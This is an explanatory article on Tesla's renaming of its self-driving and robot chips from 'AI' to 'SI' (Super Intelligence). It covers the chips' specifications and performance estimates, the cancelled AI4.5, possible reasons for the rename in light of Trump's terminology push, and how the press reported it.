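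In late November, Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to cars with AI4, according to EconoTimes. The company could have changed the label on the screens in the same update, as it did with "AI Computer" in the spring, but EconoTimes does not mention a new label.

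## What the renamed chips are and what the roadmap promises

Tesla has not published full specifications for SI4, SI5, SI6 or Dojo 3 (D3), so the table combines Musk's statements with details of the November slides from 凤凰网 and ServerNews, which relayed them from Tom's Hardware.

| | SI4 | SI5 | SI6 | Dojo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer and process | Samsung, 7 nm class | TSMC, 3 nm class; Samsung, 2 nm class | Samsung, 2 nm class | Unknown |
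| Packaging | Flip-chip | Multi-chip module | Multi-chip module | Chiplets, side by side and stacked |
| Memory | 16 GB, presumably GDDR6 | 96 GB LPDDR5 | 144 GB LPDDR6 | Stacked HBM, amount unknown |
| Power | Unknown | 250 to 800 watts | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claimed performance | Baseline | 40 times SI4 | 80 times SI4 | Unknown |
| Date | In cars since February 2023 | Volume production from April 2027 | 2029 to 2030 | Unknown |

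### SI4

Samsung makes SI4 on a 7-nanometre-class process. The number identifies a generation of manufacturing and is no longer the size of any part of the chip. A lower number generally means more transistors in the same area. The packaging is conventional, with the chip face down on a small circuit board and connected to it by bumps of solder. SemiAnalysis describes the design as very similar to the HW3 chip's, which Samsung made on an older 14-nanometre process.

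凤凰网 presumes that SI4 has 16 gigabytes of GDDR6, the kind of memory used in graphics cards. Musk gave the same amount, but not the type, on an earnings call in April 2026, when he described a plan to raise the memory of each AI4 chip from 16 to 32 gigabytes, according to *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD* (刘, 2026). The amount also fits the 32 gigabytes in the car's computer, which has two chips.

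Tesla has never published the speed of SI4, the baseline for the whole roadmap, so every performance claim for the later chips is a multiple of an unknown number.

### SI5

TSMC and Samsung will make separate versions of SI5. According to the slides, TSMC will use a 3-nanometre-class process and Samsung a 2-nanometre-class process. Some earlier reports, including HardverFokusz.hu's, give 2 nanometres for both.

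Musk posted a photograph of an early AI5 sample in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor* describes a processor surrounded by 12 SK hynix memory packages on one board. The processor is about half the size of a reticle, the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. If the final product looks the same, "multi-chip module" probably means one processor packaged with its memory, not several processors.

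On 1 October Musk cut the chip's planned memory from 144 to 72 gigabytes, to secure enough memory for Optimus production and to lower the cost. The next day he raised it to 96, because Tesla would otherwise have been the only customer for the lowest-density version of that memory, as cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026) reported. He expected the cut to 72 to have a negligible effect on Optimus because the bandwidth, the rate at which data move between memory and processor, would stay the same. He thought bandwidth was more likely than capacity to limit performance, according to IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026).

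That bandwidth is still unclear, and the published estimate of 768 to 1,536 gigabytes per second is probably wrong. Tom's Hardware made the estimate in April, and 凤凰网 repeated it in November. It assumes that each of the 12 packages has 32 data lines, or 384 in all. At 16 gigabits per second per line, a typical speed for GDDR6, that makes 768 gigabytes per second, and the newer GDDR7 could double it. But Musk has since said that the chip uses LPDDR5, a low-power memory with slower data lines. The capacity also fits LPDDR5 better, because 96 gigabytes over 12 packages is 8 per package, while a GDDR package normally holds 2 or 3. A better estimate would require knowing how many data lines the chip has.

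SI5 will draw between 250 and 800 watts, depending on how it is used. The upper figure is more than the few hundred watts that Musk gave in 2024 for Tesla's whole driving computer.

Its schedule has slipped repeatedly. Electrek (2026) noted in January that Musk was calling the design "almost done", although he had called it finished in July 2025. A marking on the chip in the April photograph suggests it was packaged in the 13th week of 2026, so physical samples, possibly working ones, existed by about the end of March. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in early December, Musk gave the second quarter of 2027 as the date for volume production, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). That agrees with the April 2027 date in EconoTimes.

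### SI6

Samsung, whose contract with Tesla runs until 2033, will make SI6 on a 2-nanometre-class process. SI6 will keep SI5's multi-chip module, which lets Tesla reuse what it learns from SI5 and holds down packaging costs. On 1 October, Musk cut SI6's planned memory from 216 gigabytes to 144 gigabytes of LPDDR6.

SI6 is expected in 2029 or 2030, at least two years after SI5. Its design could change a good deal before then, so its figures are best read as targets.

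### Dojo 3

Tesla has redesigned its training chip far more than its inference chips, and the main change is in the memory. The first Dojo chips relied on SRAM, which sits on the processor. SRAM is very fast because the data barely have to travel, but it normally needs six transistors to store one bit, so it takes up a lot of expensive silicon. The 25 chips in Tesla's wafer-sized unit had 11 gigabytes of SRAM in total, or 0.44 gigabytes each.

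That is very little for training. A network with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 200 gigabytes, which would fill 19 of the old units. Training also adds working data, which usually takes up several times as much space as the parameters. Tesla would have to split the network across many units and keep moving data between them.

D3 will use HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, instead. HBM is a stack of ordinary memory chips with thousands of tiny vertical connections running through it. These chips need only one transistor and one capacitor per bit, so a single stack can hold more than the 11 gigabytes of the old 25-chip unit. The stack sits beside the processor, and a very wide connection between the two makes up for much of the speed lost by moving the memory off the chip. Nvidia's data-centre chips also use HBM.

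Tesla also plans to build D3 from chiplets, small chips that work together as one processor. According to ServerNews, the design would combine 2.5D packaging, in which chips sit side by side on a base with very fine wiring, and 3D packaging, in which they are stacked. With chiplets, a manufacturing defect ruins one small chip instead of a large processor, but the packaging becomes more complicated and expensive.

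In July 2025 Musk wanted Dojo 3 and AI6 to be "basically the same chip", with two in a car or robot and perhaps five to twelve on a server board, according to Tom's Hardware. The November plan instead gives SI6 LPDDR6 memory and D3 stacked HBM. The two could still share an instruction set, the basic commands that software uses to control a chip, which would let Tesla run much of the same software on both.

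Tom's Hardware said in a headline that Dojo 3 was "headed to space". ServerNews wrote more cautiously that D3 would apparently be suitable for space, and that this implied at least some versions would resist radiation. It also quoted Tesla as promising to optimise D3 for "occupied space" (in translation), training and scalability. If the word on the slide was simply "space", it could mean room in a data centre or outer space. Musk's interest in putting computers into orbit makes outer space plausible.

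A chip in orbit has to withstand charged particles that the atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field mostly keep away from the ground. A particle can flip a stored bit, which would corrupt a parameter, or trigger a short circuit that destroys the chip. Radiation also wears out transistors over the years. Designers can add error-correcting codes, duplicate the most important circuits, cut the power quickly when a short circuit starts, and shield the hardware. Each measure reduces speed, takes up silicon or adds weight.

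Cooling is just as hard. Space has no air to carry heat away, so a spacecraft has to radiate it from large panels. At 60 degrees Celsius, an ideal panel gives off about 700 watts per square metre from each side. A computer that uses 100 kilowatts would therefore need at least 70 square metres of two-sided panel, and more when sunlight heats it. Tesla intends D3 to work in space, but it has so far released no radiation rating, power figure or date for the chip.

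### From 72 TOPS to 46,080

Tom's Hardware estimated the speed of the new chips by starting with HW3's speed and multiplying up from there. Tesla rates each HW3 chip at 72 TOPS, and the car's computer has two, for a total of 144. Musk has said that HW4 is three to eight times as powerful as HW3, which gives 216 to 576 TOPS for one SI4 chip. The HW3 and HW4 computers both have two chips, so the ratio is the same whether Musk meant the chip or the whole computer.

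The lower end of that range looks more likely. Each SI4 chip has three calculating units and each HW3 chip has two, so the extra unit accounts for only a 1.5-fold gain. Each unit would also have to be twice as fast for a three-fold gain, and more than five times as fast for an eight-fold gain, yet SemiAnalysis calls the design very similar. Musk's "eight times" may refer to memory bandwidth rather than calculating speed, since according to 刘 he said in April that HW3 has one-eighth of AI4's bandwidth.

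Multiplying 216 to 576 TOPS by 40 gives 8,640 to 23,040 TOPS for SI5, and multiplying it by 80 gives 17,280 to 46,080 TOPS for SI6. These are the estimates in Tom's Hardware, which the other outlets repeated.

The multiplication by 40 is the weak point. 凤凰网 explains that Musk's figure combines an eight-fold increase in raw compute with a five-fold gain from optimising the silicon. TOPS measures only raw compute, so the five-fold gain, though real, does not belong in a TOPS figure. For example, if AI4 needs five operations for a certain step and AI5 has a dedicated circuit that completes it in one, AI5 would finish that step five times as fast at the same number of operations per second.

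The 40-fold gain also does not apply to everything. Musk said on a 2025 earnings call that AI5 would be 40 times better "by some metrics". If a task spends half its time on steps that get the full 40-fold gain and half on steps that get only the eight-fold gain, the first half now takes 1/80 of the original total time and the second half takes 1/16. The whole task takes 7.5% of the original time, so it runs about 13 times as fast.

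Musk's more recent figures fit this reading. According to EconoTimes, he now puts AI5's raw compute at about ten times AI4's and expects up to 50 times the performance if Tesla designs the chip and the software together, with gains that vary by task. Dividing 50 by 10 gives the same factor of five. TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip* reported much the same ratio in the spring, with one AI5 having five times the useful compute of two AI4 chips, or ten times that of one. Faisal also cites a similar figure from Musk, of twelve times.

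No comparable breakdown exists for SI6. If SI6's 80-fold figure also includes the five-fold gain, its raw compute would be 16 times that of SI4. The table compares the results.

| Chip | Multiple of SI4 | What the multiple includes | Estimated TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI5 | 8 | Raw compute, Musk's earlier figure | 1,728 to 4,608 |
| SI5 | 10 | Raw compute, Musk's later figure | 2,160 to 5,760 |
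| SI5 | 40 | Raw compute and optimisation | 8,640 to 23,040 |
| SI6 | 16 | Raw compute, if optimisation again adds a factor of five | 3,456 to 9,216 |
| SI6 | 80 | Performance as claimed on the slides | 17,280 to 46,080 |

Two other reports support the lower estimates for SI5. HardverFokusz.hu gives 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS, without a source. cnBeta reports that one AI5 is supposed to be comparable to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia rates the best-known Hopper chip, the H100, at about 2,000 TOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. If AI5 reached 8,640 TOPS, it would equal more than four H100s, and Tesla would have little reason to compare it with one.

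SI5 is therefore more likely to reach a few thousand TOPS than 8,640 or more. Tom's Hardware's numbers are still a rough estimate of how fast a chip built like SI4 would need to be to match SI5 on the tasks that suit SI5 best. Nobody outside Tesla has published a test that establishes SI5's actual speed.

### The memory figures

The memory claims are easier to check, because Musk has given the amounts in gigabytes. According to the slides, SI5 has six times the memory of SI4, and SI6 has nine times. SI4 has 16 gigabytes, so SI5 would have 96 and SI6 would have 144, which match the amounts Musk announced at the beginning of October. 凤凰网 also says in one place that SI6 has eight times the memory, but that would be 128 gigabytes, and the same passage gives 144, so the eight is probably a mistake.

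The slides show six times AI4's memory, so Tesla must have made or revised them after Musk settled on 96 gigabytes for AI5 on 2 October. Under the earlier plan for 144 gigabytes, he had promised nine times AI4's memory, according to IT之家's *特斯拉AI4.5芯片有望明年推出，马斯克称内存太贵，从32GB降到24GB* (2026).

### Against Nvidia's Rubin

Tom's Hardware estimated that SI6 could almost equal the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin, which is 50,000 TOPS. But the estimate is a chain of multiplications that starts from HW3's 8-bit rating, so Rubin's 8-bit speed of 17,500 TOPS is the fairer comparison. By that measure, SI6 would be between 1 and 2.6 times as fast as Rubin.

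The raw compute estimate of 3,456 to 9,216 TOPS gives a very different result, as SI6 would have roughly 20% to 53% of Rubin's 8-bit speed. Both comparisons are uncertain because Tesla has not said which number formats SI6 will support. If SI6 can do 4-bit arithmetic, it should have a higher rating in that format too.

Nvidia is ahead on timing in either case. It is already shipping Rubin, while SI6 is three or four years away and will compete with Rubin's successors. However, a robot needs a chip that is fast enough and does not drain the battery too quickly, so Tesla does not have to beat Nvidia's largest chip. Peak TOPS is a poor measure of whether a chip meets those needs.

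### The cancelled AI4.5

Tesla had planned a smaller upgrade, AI4.5, for its cars before SI5. It was to have twice the memory of AI4 and about 10% more compute and bandwidth, with production starting in mid-2027. On 22 November Musk said Tesla had cut the planned memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes per chip because memory was so expensive. He added that the chip could hardly have used 32 gigabytes anyway, given its limited bandwidth.

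About ten days later, The Information reported that Musk had cancelled the AI4.5 chip. *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tesla had switched to LPDDR5X, a low-power memory used in phones, and that the chip could not move data quickly enough. This is technically plausible because each data line of LPDDR5X carries roughly half as much per second as one of GDDR6, so a chip needs about twice as many lines for the same bandwidth. Tesla has not confirmed the cancellation, and the report relies on two unnamed people, but Musk had already mentioned the bandwidth problem in public.

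The cancellation leaves Tesla without a next computer for its cars. Tesla is considering AI5 and AI6, probably in simpler versions that use less power, because the existing designs would noticeably reduce a car's range. A car that uses 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres at an average 50 kilometres per hour draws 7.5 kilowatts, so one 800-watt chip would increase its power use by more than a tenth. IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026) also reports that cars may need extra safeguards, because their safety requirements are stricter than those for the robots and data centres Tesla had in mind for the chips.

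For now, new Teslas come with SI4, a chip from early 2023. Musk says that higher memory and storage prices have doubled the cost of making it. He may be right that it is good enough for the driving he has promised, but Tesla found with HW3 that too little memory bandwidth can stop a car from running newer software. Tesla has not announced an upgrade for SI4 owners if that happens again.

### Specifications before and after the rename

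None of the known specifications changed with the names. SI4 is the same chip that Tesla has put in cars since 2023. Musk was already claiming the 40-fold gain for SI5 in 2025, and Tesla sent the design for manufacture in April 2026, months before Trump proposed the term "Super Intelligence". The memory of SI5 and SI6 did change in October, but Musk announced the cuts under the old names, two to three days before his "No more AI" post, and attributed them to supply and cost. The 80-fold figure for SI6 became public with the new name, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Dojo 3, whose design was revised the most, kept its name.

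## Why Tesla changed the name

Tesla appears to have renamed its chips without giving a reason. It had made no formal announcement by 28 October, and the outlets that described the roadmap in November quoted no explanation from Tesla or Musk. Most likely, Musk adopted Trump's term and Tesla then applied it to products it had been calling "AI". This is an inference from the timing and wording, which fit it better than they fit the two main alternatives, that the name expresses Musk's hopes for superintelligence or that it is marketing.

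### What Musk and Tesla have said

Musk came closest to giving a reason in his post of 4 October. *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (Frank, 2026) reproduces the whole post, in which the only line after "No more AI" and "SI" is "It's better". Musk may have meant that the term is more accurate, as Trump argues, that it sounds more impressive, or just that he liked it. He was comparing the two terms in general and did not mention chips.

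In November, ServerNews gave its own explanation, which was that Tesla changed the chip names because it now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That is probably right, but it doesn't explain why Tesla changed its vocabulary.

Musk had an obvious chance to explain the change at the shareholder meeting on 3 December, where he used the new term freely. According to *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, he opened with the slogan "Accelerate Amazing Abundance" and said he hoped super intelligence and robots would give nearly everyone the products and services they want. But 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, and the British site Modern Robotics & A.I., in *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), both call the next chip "AI5". Neither they nor the longer account in 凤凰网 report any remark about new chip names.

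Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, may not have adopted the term. In 财联社's transcript, which a translator prepared with the help of AI, she thanks shareholders for enabling Tesla's achievements in transport, energy and "artificial intelligence". Chinese has different words for "artificial" and "super", and the same report uses the word for "super" when describing Musk's vision of the future, so the two speakers probably used different terms in English. If so, Tesla has no strict rule about the term, even for a prepared speech to its investors nine weeks after Trump's order.

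### Taking up Trump's term

If Musk was following the government, Tesla should have started using the name only after Trump announced it, and with the same wording and scope. The evidence fits on all three points. Tesla almost certainly edited its manuals after 22 September, the day of Trump's speech to the United Nations. It used the form in Trump's order, "SI", for two separate words, whereas researchers usually write "ASI", for "artificial superintelligence", and Musk had long said "digital superintelligence". Tesla also applied the name as broadly as Trump did, even to computers that it stopped installing years ago.

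Tesla and Musk were still adding "AI" to names in the spring and summer of 2026, which is even stronger evidence that they had not yet planned to drop it in the autumn. In November 2025 Musk was already posting about chips called AI5, AI6, AI7 and AI8, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk hypes Tesla's 8th gen AI chip* (2025). In March 2026 Tesla changed the label on its car screens to "AI Computer". In April Musk congratulated the "Tesla_AI chip design team" on finishing AI5, in a post that Tom's Hardware quoted, and in July he put "AI" into the new name of SpaceX's unit.

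Several outlets linked the change to Trump as soon as Musk promised to rename SpaceXAI. The German-language story *AI wird SI* (2026) describes Musk as adopting Washington's new wording, and Fox Business titled its story *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). "Directive" is misleading, because the order did not bind SpaceX. IT Home extended the explanation to Tesla on 28 October in a story on 凤凰网, which inferred from the series of name changes that Musk seemed to be following the government, even though his relations with Trump had once been quite tense.

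The sequence of events is well documented, but Musk's motive is not. He might have followed Trump because he agreed with him, wanted his goodwill, or found the idea amusing. The inference is also weaker for Tesla than for SpaceX, because Musk personally agreed to the SpaceX name, while nobody has identified who decided to rename the chips.

### Musk's relations with Trump

Musk has experienced both the benefits of Trump's favour and the risks of losing it. He spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and then led the administration's cost-cutting drive, the Department of Government Efficiency, until May 2025. In June 2025 the two men quarrelled publicly over Trump's tax and spending bill, and Trump suggested cancelling government contracts and subsidies for Musk's companies. Musk announced a rival political party a month later. By November 2025 he was back at the White House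 as a dinner guest.

On 29 September 2026 he signed the technology companies' accord there. Sunil (2026) reports in *Musk to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI after Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ push* that the accord is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and carries no penalties. Such an accord suits a company that builds frontier AI and gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the president who offered it.

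Musk's quarrel with Trump in 2025 supports two opposite readings. Musk learned that a dispute with Trump could threaten his companies' income, which would make him more eager to please. But he also showed that he would defy Trump on something he cared about, so it would be wrong to assume that he adopts the president's words out of fear. Musk gives up little by changing a name, a much smaller matter than a spending bill, and the change gives Trump public support from the head of two of the country's best-known technology companies.

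Those companies depend on the US government in several ways. SpaceX launches satellites and astronauts for the government and needs its permission to put computers in orbit. In January 2026 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission to launch up to a million satellites to do this, and on 26 November the business outlet 第一财经 reported that SpaceX had obtained the first licence for a data centre in space.

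Tesla's most pressing business with the government in October concerned the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration made 21 requests about how Tesla had certified the car under federal safety standards, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. Tesla asked for more time to answer, and the agency allowed it only 30 days, until 30 October. By 28 October Tesla had put the government's term in its manuals. The two matters overlapped, but there is no evidence that they were connected, and the computer's name seems unlikely to matter to a safety engineer.

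Tesla also renamed its driving software in Europe in the same month as the chips. On 9 October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the software had become "Tesla Assisted Driving" there because Germany considered the old name misleading. Tesla kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. It had already made a similar change in China, where the Chinese name now means "Tesla assisted driving" and the price stayed at 64,000 yuan (刘). Tesla therefore changes a name when a government objects, and only where that government has authority.

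Tesla gave up the names "AI4" and "AI Computer" although nobody in Washington had objected to them and there was no known demand for the change. It did so within weeks of adopting a more modest name for its software in Europe, where it was responding to a complaint. In both cases it moved towards the wording that the local authorities preferred.

The federal definition might also protect Tesla. "Super Intelligence" is a much grander name than "Full Self-Driving", and a regulator or an unhappy customer could complain that a car computer is not superintelligent. Tesla could reply that it uses the term as the government does, for any system that meets the federal definition of artificial intelligence. It has no official definition to cite for "Full Self-Driving". The possible defence makes the new name less risky than it looks, though there is no sign that Tesla's lawyers thought of it.

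### How much pressure other companies felt

The other companies whose leaders signed the accord had similar reasons to please Trump, so their choices give some idea of how strong the pressure was. OpenAI and Meta are the best comparisons because both use "AI" in prominent names. OpenAI has kept its name, and Meta had not renamed Meta AI by early October. The names of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Nvidia's Rubin don't contain "AI", so those companies had less to change.

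A technology company could thus stay on good terms with the White House without renaming its brands, by signing the accord or by using the new term in speeches and posts. Musk went further than he had to, and did so early. Trump's post about "THE ENEMY" came four days after Musk's promise, so it cannot explain the SpaceX name. It could have influenced Tesla, whose manuals may have changed later in the month.

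Renaming was also easier for Musk than for most executives. He has unusually tight control of his companies and a habit of changing names, as when he turned Twitter into X in 2023. Tesla's chips were especially easy to rename because Tesla uses them in its own products and does not sell them separately, so it has no chip customers to confuse, and SI5 and SI6 are not yet on the market. OpenAI, by contrast, would have to give up one of the most famous brands in the industry to change its name.

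"Superintelligence" had some commercial appeal before Trump took it up. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Meta named its main research division Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team that November. All three used the word for something they hoped to build. Musk did not adopt it in those years, choosing names such as SpaceXAI and AI5 instead.

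### Musk's own hopes and fears

Another explanation is that the new name reflects what Musk is trying to achieve. Tom's Hardware hinted at something like this when it linked the new branding to a "'Super Intelligence' push". Musk has been predicting superintelligence for years, as these forecasts show.

| Date | Occasion | Musk's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Launch of xAI | Superintelligence in five or six years |
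| March 2024 | Post on X | AI smarter than any one person in 2025, and than all people combined by 2029 |
| June 2025 | Y Combinator event for start-up founders | Digital superintelligence in 2025 or 2026 |
| January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031 |

Between March 2024 and January 2026, Musk's dates for both milestones slipped by one to two years. His definition of superintelligence matters more to the name than these dates. At the 2025 event he defined digital superintelligence as being smarter than any human at anything, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Musk had known that definition since at least August 2014, when he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

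He has repeated such warnings ever since. In October 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon". In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He launched xAI less than four months later. At the December shareholder meeting he gave a milder warning, that people should aim for *Star Trek* and avoid *The Terminator*, as 胡 (2026) reported in *马斯克：超级智能和人形机器人技术，或将带来“全民高收入”*.

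These warnings are evidence against the view that Musk named the chips after superintelligence in the research sense, since he would have put his word for a possible threat to humanity in a car manual. They are not decisive, because his fears have never stopped him from building AI, and he has often argued that it is safer if he takes part. But if "SI" is only the government's word for AI, then "SI Computer 2.0" just means "AI Computer 2.0", and the name does not conflict with his warnings.

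Musk's companies have very large ambitions. xAI's stated goal at its launch was to understand the true nature of the universe. When SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, Musk wrote of "scaling to make a sentient sun" and argued that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years. In orbit, solar panels can work almost continuously, and a data centre needs no land or grid connection.

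Tesla's part in these plans is more practical. Musk expects Optimus to bring in about 80% of the company's revenue in the long run and the Cybercab about 15%. According to 凤凰网, Tesla plans to have 400 megawatts of computing infrastructure by the end of 2026 to train the software for its cars and robots. At the December meeting, Musk said Tesla had built part of this infrastructure, the Cortex 1 and Cortex 2 clusters, because making the driving software more efficient on AI4 had taken a great deal of training.

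A cluster that trains a robot to handle factory parts may be extremely useful without bringing anyone close to a machine that surpasses people in nearly every field. Musk connects robots to super intelligence by treating them as a way for a very capable intelligence to do physical work. He told shareholders that combining super intelligence with humanoid robots was the only path he could foresee to a good future, and said it could bring a "universal high income". On this view, a chip in Optimus contributes to his larger aim, and "SI5" is a reasonable name for it.

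Yet Tesla did not reserve the name for the chips that serve this aim. It gave the new name to SI4 and even older computers, but did not rename Dojo 3, although that chip may go to space. This pattern fits better with Tesla only replacing "AI" wherever it appeared than with the label marking progress towards superintelligence.

Musk's language at the December meeting cannot settle the matter, because by then he had been using Trump's term for two months. It is often impossible to tell whether he meant a superhuman mind or simply AI. In an example of the second meaning, the coverage in 凤凰网 describes Tesla's Megapack batteries as a way to power "super intelligence infrastructure", and a few lines away it calls the same kind of building "AI data centres". Someone who used "super intelligence" only in the research sense would not apply it to facilities that already exist.

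Musk's aims probably made the change easier, since an executive who thought superintelligence was a fantasy might have been embarrassed to print the term in a manual. But Musk had held these aims for years while naming chips "AI", so they do not explain why the names changed in October 2026.

### Marketing to investors and buyers

Tesla had good reasons in October to make its chips sound valuable. On the 21st, it reported third-quarter revenue almost unchanged at about $28 billion and operating income down 56%. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) links the fall to rising spending on AI and Optimus. Research and development costs rose 69% to $2.76 billion, and capital spending more than doubled. 苏 writes that Musk wants self-driving, robots, AI computing and in-house chips to become Tesla's new sources of growth, but that they do not yet bring in enough to change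 its finances. Investors are therefore paying mostly for future products, and calling a chip "Super Intelligence 6" might help persuade them to keep doing so.

Musk has used chips in this way before. In November 2025 he posted about AI5 to AI8 in the week when shareholders voted on his pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, and Electrek suggested that the timing was no coincidence. He used the old names then, so he did not need to call the chips super intelligent to promote them before they existed.

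The way Tesla introduced the new names also looks unlike a marketing campaign. Companies that want a name to impress people usually announce it, explain it and repeat it. Tesla started with the owner's manuals, which few investors read. The later shareholder meeting was its best opportunity of the season to promote the names, but reports of Musk's speech still used "AI5". The roadmap slides are the main evidence for a marketing motive. If Tesla made the slides for investors, it was using the names to sell its plans, but their intended audience is unknown.

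Car buyers are an even less likely target for the new name. The computer comes with the car, and Tesla sells them the software under the name FSD. More than 75% of its new customers in North America subscribed to FSD in the third quarter. A driver who wants to know whether the computer can run the latest software needs the generation number, which is the same in "AI4" and "SI4".

SpaceX, which has been on the stock market since June, provides one small test of how investors responded. Musk promised the new name on a Sunday, and SpaceX shares were up 0.3% before trading opened on Monday, according to Sunil. They had risen 7.4% on the Friday, before he posted. Shares move for many reasons, so this proves little, but investors did not visibly rush to pay more for a company with "SI" in one of its names.

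### One label for all of Musk's companies

Tesla may also have changed its names to match SpaceX's, as the two companies are working together more closely. Both are behind Terafab, a planned chip factory in Texas that should produce its first test chips in June 2027 and reach volume production at the end of 2028. In April Tom's Hardware mentioned the data centres of xAI, now a SpaceX unit, as a possible destination for AI5. Each company has also set up a special committee to consider closer ties, including a merger. Denholm told shareholders on 3 December that the talks were making progress but had not produced an agreement. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that CNBC's sources expected a deal by Christmas.

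Tesla may well have changed the name to match SpaceX's terms. Sharing terms is convenient for both if Tesla's chips are going to run SpaceX's models, and perhaps belong to the same company. The timing fits, since SpaceX made the change first.

But before October the companies already shared the label "AI", in SpaceXAI, Tesla AI and Tesla's AI chips. A wish for consistency can explain why Tesla changed its names once SpaceX had done so, but Trump's term is still needed to explain why Musk gave up "AI" in the first place.

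The new label is not used consistently either. SpaceX's first computing satellite, which may launch in the last quarter of 2027, was still called "AI1" when 第一财经 reported on the company's licence in late November.

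## How the press received the new names

Several outlets made fun of the name "SI" in October, in stories focused on Musk's promise to use it for SpaceX's AI unit. When the name appeared on Tesla's chips a month later, these outlets mostly reported it without comment, as a detail in stories about faster chips. None of the outlets in the table praised the name in a headline or opening line.

| Outlet | Date (2026) | Main news | Reason given for the name | Tone |
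|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu, Fox Business | 4 October | SpaceX unit's name | Trump's "directive" | Neutral |
| Reuters | 4 October | SpaceX unit's name | Follows Trump's push | Neutral |
| TechSpot | 5 October | SpaceX unit's name | Trump's order | Mocking |
| Frank, Jalopnik | 5 October | SpaceX unit's name | A request from Trump | Mocking |
| IT Home on 凤凰网 | 28 October | Name in Tesla's manuals | Musk seems to be following the government | Neutral |
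| Tom's Hardware | 6 November | Chips | An X user's guess about Trump | Neutral |
| ServerNews | 7 November | Chips | Tesla's change of vocabulary | Neutral |
| Kuai Keji on 凤凰网 | 8 November | Chips | None | Neutral |

### SpaceXSI in the October news

Fox Business had published a story by 4:22 pm Eastern time on the Sunday of Musk's post, and Reuters followed within the hour. Reuters reported only that Musk "would rename" the unit, while Chu wrote in the Fox Business headline that Musk "rebrands" it, as though the change had already happened. The Fox Business summary described "another identity change just months after" SpaceX absorbed xAI, which was the closest either outlet came to expressing skepticism.

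Both put "super intelligence" in quotation marks, as did Sunil in the American Bazaar. Reporters often do this with a term they attribute to somebody else and have not adopted. The picture agency EPA supplied the photograph of Trump and Musk that appeared with the Reuters story under the title "US President Trump hosts super intelligence meeting at White House", but wrote in the caption that the meeting was about "artificial intelligence".

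The jokes came from two sites that write informally about most subjects, so the tone partly reflects their usual style. TechSpot, a computer hardware site, opened its article with "WTF?!" in bold. At Jalopnik, a car site, Frank wrote that the new name "rolls off the tongue like Lake Amerigo Vespucci", apparently a dig at Trump's habit of renaming bodies of water. The picture above the article showed Musk pulling a face at his phone.

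TechSpot also argued that the new term is confusing when Mark Zuckerberg uses it, because he already talks a lot about superintelligence in the research sense. It added that few people were using the term apart from Musk, Zuckerberg and the agencies that had no choice, and that it was "hard to imagine that will change". This list left out Michael Dell, who had used the term in a product post five days earlier. Tesla's later adoption is only weak evidence against the prediction, because Musk also runs Tesla.

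The Russian site ServerNews, which covers servers and data centres, took a drier tone. In an October headline, it wrote that Musk had promised the new name "по заветам Трампа", roughly "in accordance with Trump's precepts". The phrase recalls the Soviet formula "in accordance with Lenin's precepts" and makes Musk sound like a dutiful follower. A month later, ServerNews ran a story on Tesla's chips without this irony and listed the October headline beneath it.

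### Did Trump ask companies to change the name?

All of these outlets connected the SpaceX name with Trump. Reuters, Sunil and Open Magazine's *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Will Become SpaceXSI After Trump’s AI Renaming Order* (2026) used "following" or "after", which gives the order of events and lets readers infer the cause. TechSpot stated the cause, writing that the change "all stems from" Trump's campaign for the term.

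Jalopnik went furthest. According to the summary attached to Frank's article, SpaceXAI was changing its name "because President Donald Trump requested tech companies to rebrand" the technology. The public record supports neither of the two claims in that sentence.

The first claim is that Trump had made such a request. TechSpot, Sunil and Open Magazine correctly reported that his order was for federal agencies. The UN remark that Reuters quoted was a hope about documents, not a request to companies. Trump could have asked Musk privately when they met at the White House on 29 September, but neither Reuters nor TechSpot reported that he did.

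The second claim is that the request caused the change. Trump's campaign very probably influenced Musk, but the only reason Musk gave was that "SI" is better.

Frank was more careful in the article itself, writing that the new name "follows President Donald Trump's push". The error is in the summary, which search engines and social networks often show under a headline. People who read only the summary would have seen only the stronger claim.

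### The name on Tesla's manuals and chips

IT Home's story of 28 October on 凤凰网 was about the name itself. Its headline began, in translation, "Dropping AI for SI". Under a subheading about why Tesla had made the change, IT Home inferred that Musk "seems" to be following the government, but it quoted nobody from Tesla on the subject.

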